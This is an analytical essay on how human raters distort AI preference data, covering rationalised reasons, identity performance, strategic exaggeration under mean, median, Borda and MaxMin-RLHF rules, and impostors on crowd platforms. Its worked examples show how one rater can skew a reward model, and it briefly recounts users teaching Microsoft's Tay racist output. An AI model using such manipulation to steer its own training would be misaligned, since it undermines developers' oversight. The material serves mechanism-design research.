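Asking people to explain their judgements can produce inaccurate reasons, even when nobody mentions identity. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

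Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation rely on shared ideas about what usually makes someone like a pair of stockings, such as a finer knit, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. Onlookers who know only the circumstances can therefore often give the same explanation as the person who made the choice. Later critics objected that people explain their decisions more accurately when they describe them while making them, or when they had been paying attention to the cause. The result therefore doesn't make every stated reason worthless, but it does mean that a sincere reason can be wrong. A rater may give a post a 4 because it followed three harmless ones. If the instructions then invite her to say how her background affected her reading, they suggest a plausible explanation, and she may believe it.

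A reason given in this way is a rationalised reason, and it need not affect the label. But Wilson and Jonathan Schooler showed in 1991 that looking for reasons can change the preference itself. They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams, but 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The researchers had told the second group that the list was only for organising their thoughts and that they would not have to hand it in, so a wish to impress a reader is unlikely to explain the difference.

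Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who have to give reasons for their opinion of a jam think of the features that are easiest to put into words, whether or not those had mattered, and then adjust their rating to fit. In later work by Wilson and others, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later than students who had just chosen. This suggests the new preference may not last. Jam and posters are matters of taste, and a moral judgement may benefit from being spelled out. Still, a harm score might easily move towards whatever is easiest to write fifty words about, which for many raters would be a slur or a personal memory rather than a vague sense of menace.

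Writing reasons for a reader introduces accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that the effects of accountability depend heavily on what people know about the audience. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues. Some expected to remain anonymous, and others expected to justify themselves to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them, while those facing an audience with unknown views thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from any side.

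People who commit to a view and only then learn that they must justify it tend to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know the audience's views, and think the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their answer.

Identity-based justification meets only some of these conditions. After the first post, raters know they will have to explain every label, so they can think ahead. But a requester that recruits only Muslims has already hinted at its views, which should push raters towards conformity. If it recruited many kinds of raters and asked only "Why this score?", they would have less to conform to, and asking for reasons might produce more careful labels.

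### The removal test

These findings suggest that the different kinds of answer can be told apart by asking whether the label would change without the audience, the request for a reason, or the stakes. Without the audience, nobody could connect the label to the rater. Without the request, nobody would ever have asked her to explain it. Without the stakes, her pay, her future work and the behaviour of the trained model would be the same whatever she entered.

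| Kind of answer | Without the audience | Without the request | Without the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | Changes | May change, because the request calls a reader to mind | Usually stays |
| Identity performance, to gain acceptance | Changes | May change, for the same reason | Usually stays |
| Identity performance, to win something for the group | Stays, if anonymous labels still count | Usually stays | Changes |
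| Expressive responding, for the rater's own satisfaction | Stays | Usually stays | Stays |
| Sincere activation | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Preference altered by the search for reasons | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Honest label with a rationalised reason | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The entries follow from the definitions and research above, but real motives mix. For example, a crowd worker who flatters the requester only to get paid would change her label if either the audience or the pay disappeared. The test also compares what one person would do under different conditions, and she can't go through each of them afresh because she can't forget that someone asked her for a reason. Researchers can randomly assign raters to different conditions, but that gives an average effect and doesn't show which raters changed their labels.

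Sincere activation and the jam effect have identical rows in the table because both depend on the request and both persist in private. They differ in whether the new reading reflects something in the post or merely something that was easy to say about it. One could test this by having the rater score the post again a few weeks later, without asking for a reason. If she noticed a sneer that is really there because she remembered the school gate, the higher score should last, whereas a shift like the one in the poster study should fade.

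The test can miss expressive responding. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, found that this behaviour seems to owe more to internal factors than to a desire for others to hear, so removing the audience may not expose it. A rater who thinks a post deserves a 3 may enter a 5 because condemning it feels good, even with nobody watching and nothing at stake. Her 5 passes every part of the test and fits the definition of a private judgement, although she doesn't believe it. Detecting this would require giving her a reason to be accurate rather than removing the audience or the stakes, but a harm score has no correct answer to reward.

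A label that changes when a rater has to give a reason is not necessarily worse, because accountability can make people think harder. A rater who gives a post a 4 with a reason and a 2 without one may have read it properly only when asked for the reason.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the Muslim rater privately thinks posts about prayer rooms deserve a 3 on Monday, but enters a 4 because she thinks the requester wants one. By Friday, after a week of writing reasons to suit the requester, she reads another such post and privately thinks it deserves a 4. An experiment by Higgins and Rholes in 1978 supports the possibility of such a change. People who described a man to suit a reader's known opinion of him later remembered him in line with their own slanted description. Removing the audience would have lowered the rater's label to 3 on Monday but would make no difference by Friday. Her early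 labels are therefore distorted and her late ones are private judgements, even though the late ones grew out of the early ones and the data show only 4s. The Friday labels are honest, but they may be a poor guide to the views of Muslims who have never spent a week rating posts.

A different rater finds the post a clear 4 but enters a 3, because she doesn't want to confirm the stereotype that Muslims take offence easily. She would rate it higher without an audience. This is also identity performance, since she is holding back to manage what outsiders think of her group. Her written reason will probably sound balanced and may mention the shortage of textbooks. A developer watching for performance would look for dramatic justifications and would trust hers. If she would give a 3 even in private, because she habitually discounts her own annoyance, then 3 is her private judgement, however she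 came by the habit.

A rater may be personally unbothered by the post but enter a 4 and write that many Muslims would find it hurtful. The result of the removal test then depends on how she understood the question. If she took "harmful" to mean harmful to people like her, she would also enter a 4 in private, and her label is a sincere prediction about others. If she entered a 4 only because she felt that the requester had hired her as a spokeswoman, her label would drop to 2 without an audience.

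Even raters who sincerely answer for their group can mislead whoever uses the data. If six of ten Muslim raters would privately give the post a 2 and the other four would give it a 4, their average is 2.8. If all ten instead report what they believe the community thinks, and all believe it is a 4, the average rises to 4 and their disagreement disappears from the data. The developers would then be treating ten guesses about the community's opinion as ten independent opinions. They could avoid much of this by asking each rater both about her own reaction and about how she expects others in her group to react.

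In the last case, the rater gives an honest label but invents the reason. She gives the post a 4 because its clipped tone irritated her, then writes about discrimination at school. She may believe that the memory explains her score, as the shoppers believed their reasons for choosing stockings, or she may have made up the incident to reach fifty words. Either way, no removal would change the 4, and a reward model trained only on scores would be unaffected. The invented reason becomes a problem if the developers use it as well, for example to decide which raters have relevant experience or to group them by the values they express. They would then be sorting people by their explanations, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that an outsider with a conventional idea of Muslim women could have written a similar one.

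## Overstating a preference to influence the model

In strategic exaggeration, a rater overstates a preference to move the trained model towards what she wants. For example, one rater gave the prayer-room post a 5 so that the company would take Muslims' complaints more seriously. Unlike a performer, a strategist cares about the label's effect on the model rather than on a reader. She would still enter a 5 if the developers trained on the labels without reading them, but would have no reason to if they read the labels and then deleted them before training.

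### The mean and the median

Suppose five raters are deciding how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developers use the mean of their answers. The raters want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the mean of their honest answers is 5.2. If the rater who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6, the level she wants.

Her best answer depends on how she expects the others to answer. If they wanted 6, 7, 8 and 9, she would report 1 to lower the mean from 7.2 to 6.2. A strategist reports a number further from the average she expects than her true preference is, whereas a performer usually moves towards what her audience approves of.

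The other raters can exaggerate too. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes an earlier result that if everybody wants something different and votes strategically, at most one person gives an answer between the two extremes. Here the five would report 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10. The mean is then 5, and nobody can do better by changing their own answer. The chatbot has hardly changed, but anyone who studied the labels to learn how much people disagree would find two opposing groups at the extremes instead of a range of mostly moderate opinions.

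If the developers used the median (the middle of the five answers), the result would be 5 whether the rater who wants 6 reported 6 or 10, because both are above the middle. She could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would take it further from 6. This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has one favourite value and likes a result less the further it lies from that favourite on either side. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that people with such preferences never gain by lying under a median rule, whatever the others report. A rater who would accept a very strict chatbot or a very lax one but hates a compromise might still gain by lying.

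Puppe and Rollmann tested the mean and an adjusted median on 120 people in groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three public projects, and participants earned more the closer the result came to an ideal split the researchers had assigned them. Under the mean, participants tended to vote for an extreme when they could easily see that it was their best strategy. None of the 288 group decisions under the mean matched what honest votes would have produced, compared with 13.5 per cent under the adjusted median. People voted honestly more often under the median, but many still chose dishonest votes that neither helped nor hurt them. Raters have much less reason to behave this way, because these participants knew the rule, had money at stake and shared the decision with only four others.

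### What one strategist can do to a reward model

Reward models usually learn from choices between pairs of answers, so a rater can't enter an extreme score, but she can exaggerate a preference by voting for it more consistently than she honestly would. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, more one-sided choices produce a larger score gap, so a rater with a mild preference who votes the same way every time looks like one with a strong preference.

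*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of what such raters can achieve. In its model, k raters each compare n pairs of answers that the developers have fixed in advance. Every answer has known features, and a rater's reward for it is the sum of those features, each multiplied by her private weight for that feature. An honest rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic rater chooses as if she had different ones. The training method turns all the raters' choices into a policy, which determines the chatbot's answers, and each rater judges that policy by her true weights.

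A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever the others do. For every rater i, every set of false weights and every possible set of choices by the others, it must be true that

i's expected reward if she chooses by her true weights ≥ i's expected reward if she chooses by false weights

MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a chatbot to serve the worst-off group, fails this test with only two raters. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, each answer has two features, which can be read as useful detail and caution. Answer a has the features (½, ½) and answer b has (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares equally about both, with weights (½, ½).

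| Weights | Reward from answer a | Reward from answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true: (1, 0) | 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 0.5 | 1 × ¾ + 0 × 0 = 0.75 |
| Rater 2, true: (½, ½) | ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5 | ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = 0.375 |
| Rater 1, false: (1, −1) | 1 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 0 | 1 × ¾ − 1 × 0 = 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the lower of the two rewards is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so the method picks a. If rater 1 pretends to hate caution, the lower reward for a falls to 0 and the method picks b. Rater 1 now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and rater 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.375. The lie works because the method favours whoever seems worst off, and rater 1 has made it seem that answer a gives her nothing. If the chatbot could alternate between the answers, the method would choose b four times in seven, and rater 1 would still gain, averaging 0.64.

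A lie can also harm the other raters far more than it helps the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up all raters' rewards. Suppose nine of ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about brevity. Answer a scores just under 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for brevity, and slightly more than a's accuracy score for containing proverbs, which no rater values. If all the raters are honest, a gets a total of about 9 and b gets 0.01. But if the tenth rater claims to value proverbs with a weight of 9, b wins narrowly. Her lie gains her 0.01 and cuts the reward of each of the other nine from just under 1 to 0.

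This example relies on a method that lets one person claim a weight nine times as large as anybody else's. Developers could stop the lie from working by putting every rater's weights on a common scale, but they would then also ignore honest differences in how strongly people feel.

Ordinary pooled training counts each choice once, which limits how much one rater can overstate a preference. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this training implicitly works like a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every comparison it wins, and that raters can gain by lying under such a count. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two raters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A falls to 6 and B has the highest score. If the developers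 then train the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer, it will learn to give the minority's favorite.

### The cost of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof training method must sometimes serve its raters very badly. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. According to this theorem, if an election can have three or more outcomes, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying is dictatorship, where one fixed voter always gets her favourite.

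An election becomes a training problem if each candidate is an answer and each voter is a rater. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice just under 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to be a dictatorship or be unable to choose more than two answers. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the others all love her second choice, the dictatorship produces a total reward of about 1, when her second choice would have produced almost k, the number of raters. A method restricted to two answers does badly when nobody likes either of them.

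Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. If every rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the winner picks an answer that only she likes, when the second choice would have pleased everyone almost as much as their favourite. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible result, where k is the number of raters. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit.

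Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get a more hopeful result for a chatbot that chooses between only two answers at a time. The theorem doesn't apply to two outcomes, because voting for the answer you like less can only help it win. The methods they study decide each pair by a separate vote and record only which answer a rater prefers, so she can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers it. They also show that pooled RLHF approaches such a vote if raters always choose the answer they prefer.

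This result differs from the Borda example because the two cases assume that developers use the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a chatbot that gives each answer about as often as the fitted formula predicts. A false vote for C over A would then make the chatbot give C more often, which the rater who lied would dislike. In the Borda example, the chatbot gives only the top answer, so C never appears and the false vote doesn't harm the rater.

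Methods that ignore strength of feeling let a large majority's mild preference prevail over a small group's intense one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for random dictatorship, one of these methods, the resulting loss of benefit has no upper limit. When they applied it to four sets of real choices, including one from 2,387 people comparing chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit, because opinions in those data did not divide that way.

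### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. The developers estimate each rater's weights from her own choices, with a margin of error, and take the median weight across raters for each feature. They then choose a policy pessimistically, picking the one with the best worst-case result across the true weights those margins allow.

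The method requires that the features are known, that their rewards add up, and that the chatbot can supply any combination of features, so that more of one never means less of another. The best policy then maximizes every feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes every feature whose median weight is negative. A rater who likes caution can change the outcome by lying about it only if she turns caution's median weight from positive to negative, which would hurt her.

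This assumption is often unrealistic, since an answer can't be both exhaustive and brief. Puppe and Rollmann's participants faced the same difficulty because their budget was fixed. If three people propose to split 100 units as 50-50-0, 50-0-50 and 0-50-50, the median for each project is 50, and the medians add up to 150. The researchers had to scale the medians to fit the budget, so lying could again help a participant. In one of their cases, a participant whose ideal split was 20-20-60 could get exactly that by voting for 35-35-30 if the others voted honestly. Such opportunities were hard to spot, and no participant managed to exploit one.

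The method is only approximately strategyproof because errors in estimating the weights can flip the sign of a median. The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The limit also depends on how well a rater's comparisons cover the policies that her lies might bring about. OpenAI's raters each ranked answers to only 5 to 20 prompts, which is not much data for estimating a separate weight for every feature that matters.

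The proof that the method approaches the best policy as raters are added also has a gap. It assumes that the median converges on the mean, which need not happen when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 30 per cent of raters give caution a weight of 1 and the other 70 per cent mildly dislike it, giving it −0.1. The mean is 0.23, so the policy with the highest total reward would be cautious. The median is −0.1 however many raters take part, so the method would remove as much caution as possible. It would protect the developers from exaggeration but overrule a minority with strong, honest feelings, which pluralistic reward models are supposed to prevent.

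### Paying for honesty

Economists often prefer to charge people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that each report a reward model to whoever trains the chatbot. It finds that when the trainer tries to maximise total welfare without charging payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting. For example, a group can understate how much it likes one answer so that the chatbot more often gives another that the group likes better.

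Several proposals adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which each participant pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose one group would pay $6 for a strict chatbot, while two others would pay $3 and $2 for a lenient one. The strict version wins by 6 to 5, and the first group pays the $5 that the others lose. If the first group valued strictness at only $4 but claimed $6, it would still win, but it would pay $5 for something worth $4 to it.

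Such a rule might suit companies that want to influence a shared model, but crowd workers expect to receive money rather than pay it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also mentions peer prediction, which pays raters based on how their answers relate to other people's.

Developers can also give some raters more weight than others. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users an answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and treating a preference for the stronger model's answer as a sign of a good rater. This should catch careless users, but a strategic rater could answer the ordinary questions honestly and lie only on the subject where she wants to influence the model.

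### Do raters have a reason to do this?

A rater can exaggerate strategically only if she has a preference, knows roughly how the developers will use her label, cares how the trained model turns out and expects her label to affect it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot, so many labels may not reflect a preference the rater already had.

Raters may not know enough to exaggerate well. In the five-rater example, the one who wanted 6 had to know the rule and guess the other answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accepts that ignorance reduces the temptation to exaggerate, but warns that developers often can't guarantee that raters will stay ignorant, just as they can't rely on secrecy for computer security. Raters can also act on a crude theory. A rater who believes that high harm scores make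 a chatbot stricter can enter a 5 without knowing about medians.

People do act on their theories of how an algorithm learns when the result affects them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player built for the study. Participants who were told that the recommendation algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told it learned mainly from listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, so Cen and colleagues doubt that they were mainly trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones. Unlike these participants, who were shaping their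 own playlists, raters usually shape a product for strangers.

Some paid participants will give up money to influence a model that only other people will face. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people on Prolific to play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did. In the second, with 335 people, participants who were training an AI that only others would face also did this, about as often as those who would face it themselves. The amounts were tiny. Participants received 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

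This is the closest evidence to strategic exaggeration by raters, but it has other possible explanations. Participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on the screen to remind them that an AI was learning from them, while the control group never saw it. The picture could have made them feel watched, so the effect might be partly impression management. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants might have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives.

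Two later papers also provide evidence against careful calculation. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour in a later session, although they knew their choices no longer trained anything. Someone acting strategically would have gone back to taking the money. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants rejected unfair offers, although they could have earned more by accepting them, both immediately and later. People seem to behave differently when they know they are training an AI, but they may be doing what feels right rather than working out how to influence the model.

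Unpaid users have tried to steer a model. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Paid raters have less freedom to do this. Coyne describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75 per cent agreement as a soft minimum. This screening might have excluded a rater who openly pursued her own agenda.

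Nobody seems to have shown that paid raters exaggerate strategically in a real labelling job. There is much better evidence that raters could influence a model by lying than that they try to. The mathematical papers assume that raters will lie if they benefit from it and work out the consequences, and the experiments involve games and playlists. Strategic exaggeration could still happen undetected, since few researchers have looked for it and an exaggerated rating of 5 looks the same as an honest one.

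### Small groups and extra weight

A rater in a large pool has little reason to exaggerate her preference. If she overstates it by four points, the mean of 2,000 raters moves by only 0.002 points. But if the developers compute a separate score for her group and it has 20 raters, the group's mean moves by 0.2 points. Five members who agreed to exaggerate by four points each could move it by a full point.

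The effect on the chatbot depends on how the developers combine the groups. If ten groups count equally, her 0.2 becomes 0.02 in the overall score, still ten times her influence in the pool. If the chatbot serves whichever group has the lowest score, and that group is hers, the other groups don't dilute her exaggeration. Separate scores protect small groups from large ones, but they also give each member of a small group more power to distort the result. Members may also have more reason to exaggerate. Cen and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which users, particularly those from minorities, overstate how much they differ from others so that a recommendation algorithm doesn't mistake them for the majority.

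A rater may not know the size of her group, but a screening question that admits only Muslims from one country suggests that it is small. If she is also asked to explain every label by her identity, she can infer that the developers care about her answer as a Muslim. She may conclude, perhaps rightly, that her label matters more than it would in an ordinary labeling job.

Raters can also use their explanations to gain influence. Developers might reasonably give more weight to raters with relevant experience, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* raises the possibility of unequal weights for more experienced or more highly rated raters. Suppose 19 raters give a post an average harm score of 3 on a five-point scale, and the twentieth gives it a 5. With equal weights, the mean is 3.1. If she writes that she has lived through this situation and the developers triple her weight, the mean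 rises to 3.27. She could not have raised it that far with her score alone, because she would have had to enter about 8.5 on a scale that stops at 5.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes a possible system in which a language model converts a rater's comments into a numerical rating. A rater who had already entered the maximum score could then push the result further by using stronger words in the comments.

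Both possibilities undermine the protection that voting methods offer. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee for random dictatorship holds for any set of weights, even if raters don't know them, but only if the developers fix the weights before the reports arrive. If developers give extra weight to raters with moving stories, a rater can vote honestly and still gain by exaggerating her story. Developers could avoid this by setting weights from information collected before labelling begins. But they would then have to ignore what a rater reveals about her experience of a particular post, which was one of the main reasons for asking her to explain each label.

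## False claims about identity

A rater who writes that she has lived through a situation may be making it up, and may not belong to the group she claims to speak for. A rater makes a false identity claim by reporting membership in a group she doesn't belong to, or by concealing membership in one she does. The two main reasons for doing so are to qualify for paid work and to protect privacy.

People who want the work will claim whatever identity the job requires. If a job is open only to Muslims, some non-Muslims will say they are Muslim, while no Muslim has a financial reason to deny it, so the group gains false members. People who want privacy are trying to avoid being described accurately. A 34-year-old Muslim woman who distrusts the requester may enter "no religion" and an age of 45. Her labels then count as those of an older woman without a religion, so the Muslim group loses a real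 member and the age data become slightly less accurate.

*A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial about mental health research, lists political aims and a wish for attention as further possible motives. A rater with a political aim could pretend to be Muslim so that their exaggerated answers receive whatever extra weight the developers give to Muslims.

### Claiming membership to get the work

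Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify, for example about their demographics or the products they owned. Some participants were told the eligibility criterion in the study, some worked out which answer had disqualified them after being turned away, and others guessed from their experience of similar studies. Leaving the criterion out of the advertisement may therefore not hide it from experienced workers.

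Wessling, Huber and Netzer give examples of workers who changed their answers to get into studies. One study was open only to people who ate at burger restaurants at least once a month. Its three screening questions let in 1,754 workers, 149 of them after more than one attempt. Another 100 tried several times without finding the right combination of answers. Of two medical studies, one was for smokers over 50 and the other for active athletes under 35. Seventeen per cent of the respondents in the smokers' study had also taken part in the athletes' study, using the same accounts.

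Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, compared workers' claims with the laboratory's records of about 45,000 workers from earlier studies. Hydock advertised a seven-minute survey for "women only" that paid 50 cents. Of the 240 respondents with earlier records, 31 (12.9 per cent) had previously said they were men. Nine of those 31 said so again at the end of this survey, which looks more like inattention than deceit.

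Hydock also tried hiding the criterion. Workers answered twelve questions about themselves for 10 cents, and only those who had answered "female" went on to the main survey. This time 4 of the 208 with earlier records (1.9 per cent) had previously said they were men. When the survey was for people over 35, 13 of the 124 respondents with records (10.5 per cent) were impostors when the advertisement stated the criterion, and none of the 138 were when it was hidden. Hydock ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning workers at random, but reversing the order in the second experiment gave much the same result.

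The share of impostors in a sample differs from the share of outsiders who lie. Men made up nearly half of those who took the twelve-question survey. If men and women were equally likely to see the "women only" advertisement and want the work, about one in six of the men who saw it and wanted the work took the survey anyway, or one in nine excluding those who later gave their gender correctly.

Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers ran a randomised experiment within a survey about flu vaccination and found that payment led people to lie about their eligibility, but that the amount made no difference. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that between 10 and 23 per cent of participants misled the researchers. If raters behave the same way, paying them less would not stop them from lying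 about their identity.

### The arithmetic of rare groups

Even a low rate of lying can produce a sample of a rare group that is mostly impostors. Suppose a requester screens 10,000 people for a group that includes 2 per cent of them. All 200 members say they belong, and 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490 people, falsely say the same. The requester accepts 690 raters, 71 per cent of whom are impostors, although more than 95 per cent of the people screened told the truth.

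The table keeps the rate of false claims at 5 per cent and changes only the size of the group.

| Share of people who belong | Real members in 10,000 | False claims | Impostors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 2% | 200 | 490 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 498 | 91% |

If p is the share who belong and f is the share of outsiders who claim to, then

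impostors as a share of those accepted = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If 5 per cent of outsiders falsely claim to belong to a group, impostors outnumber members when the group makes up less than about 4.8 per cent of the people screened. If 10,000 people are screened for a group that makes up 2 per cent of them, no more than 22 of the 9,800 outsiders, or about one in 440, could make a false claim if impostors are to be at most a tenth of the accepted raters.

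Honest mistakes alone could exceed that limit. In Hydock's records, about 1 per cent of workers' later answers on age or gender did not match their first. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 raters belong to a group, and 1 per cent of the other 9,800 tick its box by accident. Those 98 raters would make up about a third of the people recorded as members.

This explains how most screening answers can be honest while most participants are impostors, as Chandler and Paolacci's subtitle says. According to *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, Wessling and colleagues identified between 24 and 83 per cent of respondents as probable impostors, depending on the study. The same explanation may account for part of that range.

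False claims about identity are an especially serious problem for developers who want to represent several groups, because each added criterion makes the group rarer. A request for Muslim women over 30 from one country might match very few workers on a platform, so most of the people who answer could be impostors even if nearly everyone on the platform is honest.

### Lying to protect privacy

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked Mechanical Turk workers when they lie. They collected 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6 per cent said they would answer a question untruthfully if it felt like a violation of their privacy, and 17.1 per cent said they would do so if they feared the answer could count against them. Respondents said they answer untruthfully about age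 (52.0 per cent), gender (41.5 per cent) and education (32.2 per cent).

Workers have some reason to worry about being identified. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a web search for a worker's Mechanical Turk account number, which every requester sees, could reveal the worker's full name, photographs and product reviews. Some inaccurate answers may also result from poorly fitting questions rather than secrecy. In the same survey, 38.2 per cent said that questions about gender often failed to capture their identity, so some may have chosen the closest available option.

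People who say that they lie in surveys may also be lying in this one, and the errors could go either way. Workers who are embarrassed about lying would deny it and lower the figures, while those who ticked every box to finish quickly would raise them. If a fifth of the remaining respondents ticked everything, the figure for age among the others would be 40 per cent instead of 52. If a fifth ticked at random, the figure would hardly change, because random ticking also produces about 50 per cent. Kay (2025), who studied contradictory answers on Mechanical Turk, concluded that data from the platform "simply cannot be trusted", which would rule out this survey too.

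The survey suggests that many workers consider it acceptable to lie about themselves in some circumstances, but it doesn't show how often they do. If half of all workers lied about their age in one job out of fifty, only 1 per cent of recorded ages would be false, which would fit the 1 per cent of mismatched answers in Hydock's records. But a worker who always gives the same false age produces no mismatch, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be higher for questions about religion or migration, which many people would find more intrusive than a question about age.

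Concealment affects a small group much more than a large one. If 60 of the 200 members in the earlier example say they belong to the majority, the small group loses 30 per cent of its raters, while the majority grows by less than 1 per cent. The 140 who remain may also differ from the 60 who concealed their identity. If people who have suffered abuse over their religion are the most likely to conceal it, the group's recorded labels will understate how much abusive posts bother its members.

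Raters who only want to hide their identity can also add false members to the small group. Suppose 2 per cent of the 9,800 outsiders hide their religion by picking one of seven wrong answers at random. About 28 of these 196 people will be counted in the small group.

### Impostors in recent health research

Recent reports from health research show how impostors respond when asked to speak or write about their experience. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (2026) describes two American projects that recruited Black, Latino and, in one case, American Indian participants, and gave each a $50 gift card. In the Los Angeles project, some people in online group discussions refused to turn on their cameras and typed answers that matched web pages word for word or read like AI-generated text. In the other project, more than half of the interested people completed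 their consent forms within the same three hours, and more than half of that group said they had had cancer.

Researchers in South Dakota received emails containing the sentence "I identify as American Indian". An enrolled tribal member on the staff pointed out that people there customarily name their tribe. Different senders had also used identical text. In a British project, *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, the researchers suspected seven people in the first two online discussion groups, partly because their answers showed little familiarity with British supermarkets.

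It is hard to say how common such cases are. The editorial on impostors cites a finding that up to 68 per cent of researchers suspect impostors or fraudulent data in online research, but these are suspicions rather than confirmed cases. *Detecting Deception and Ensuring Data Integrity* (2025) gives counts from a smartphone trial that recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2021 and 2022 and paid up to $152. The team flagged 501 (26 per cent) of the 1,928 people who had passed an initial screening. But 301 of those flagged had filled in the form more than once and 156 had given an invalid address, so the figure is a poor measure of how many lied about belonging to a group.

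These rates may not apply to raters. Someone who answers a Facebook advertisement can disappear afterwards, whereas a rater on an established platform risks losing an account and an approval record. But the health researchers caught many impostors by phoning them or seeing them on camera, and an ordinary labelling job involves neither.

### Remedies and their costs

Hydock's results favour hiding the criterion, but this becomes expensive when the group is rare. In the experiment on age, Hydock paid 700 people 10 cents each for screening and found 193 who qualified, at a cost of about 36 cents each. At the same rate, finding each real member of a group that makes up 2 per cent of those screened would cost $5. Requesters could save this money by turning people away unpaid, but when Hydock asked 314 workers about this, over 99 per cent considered it unfair.

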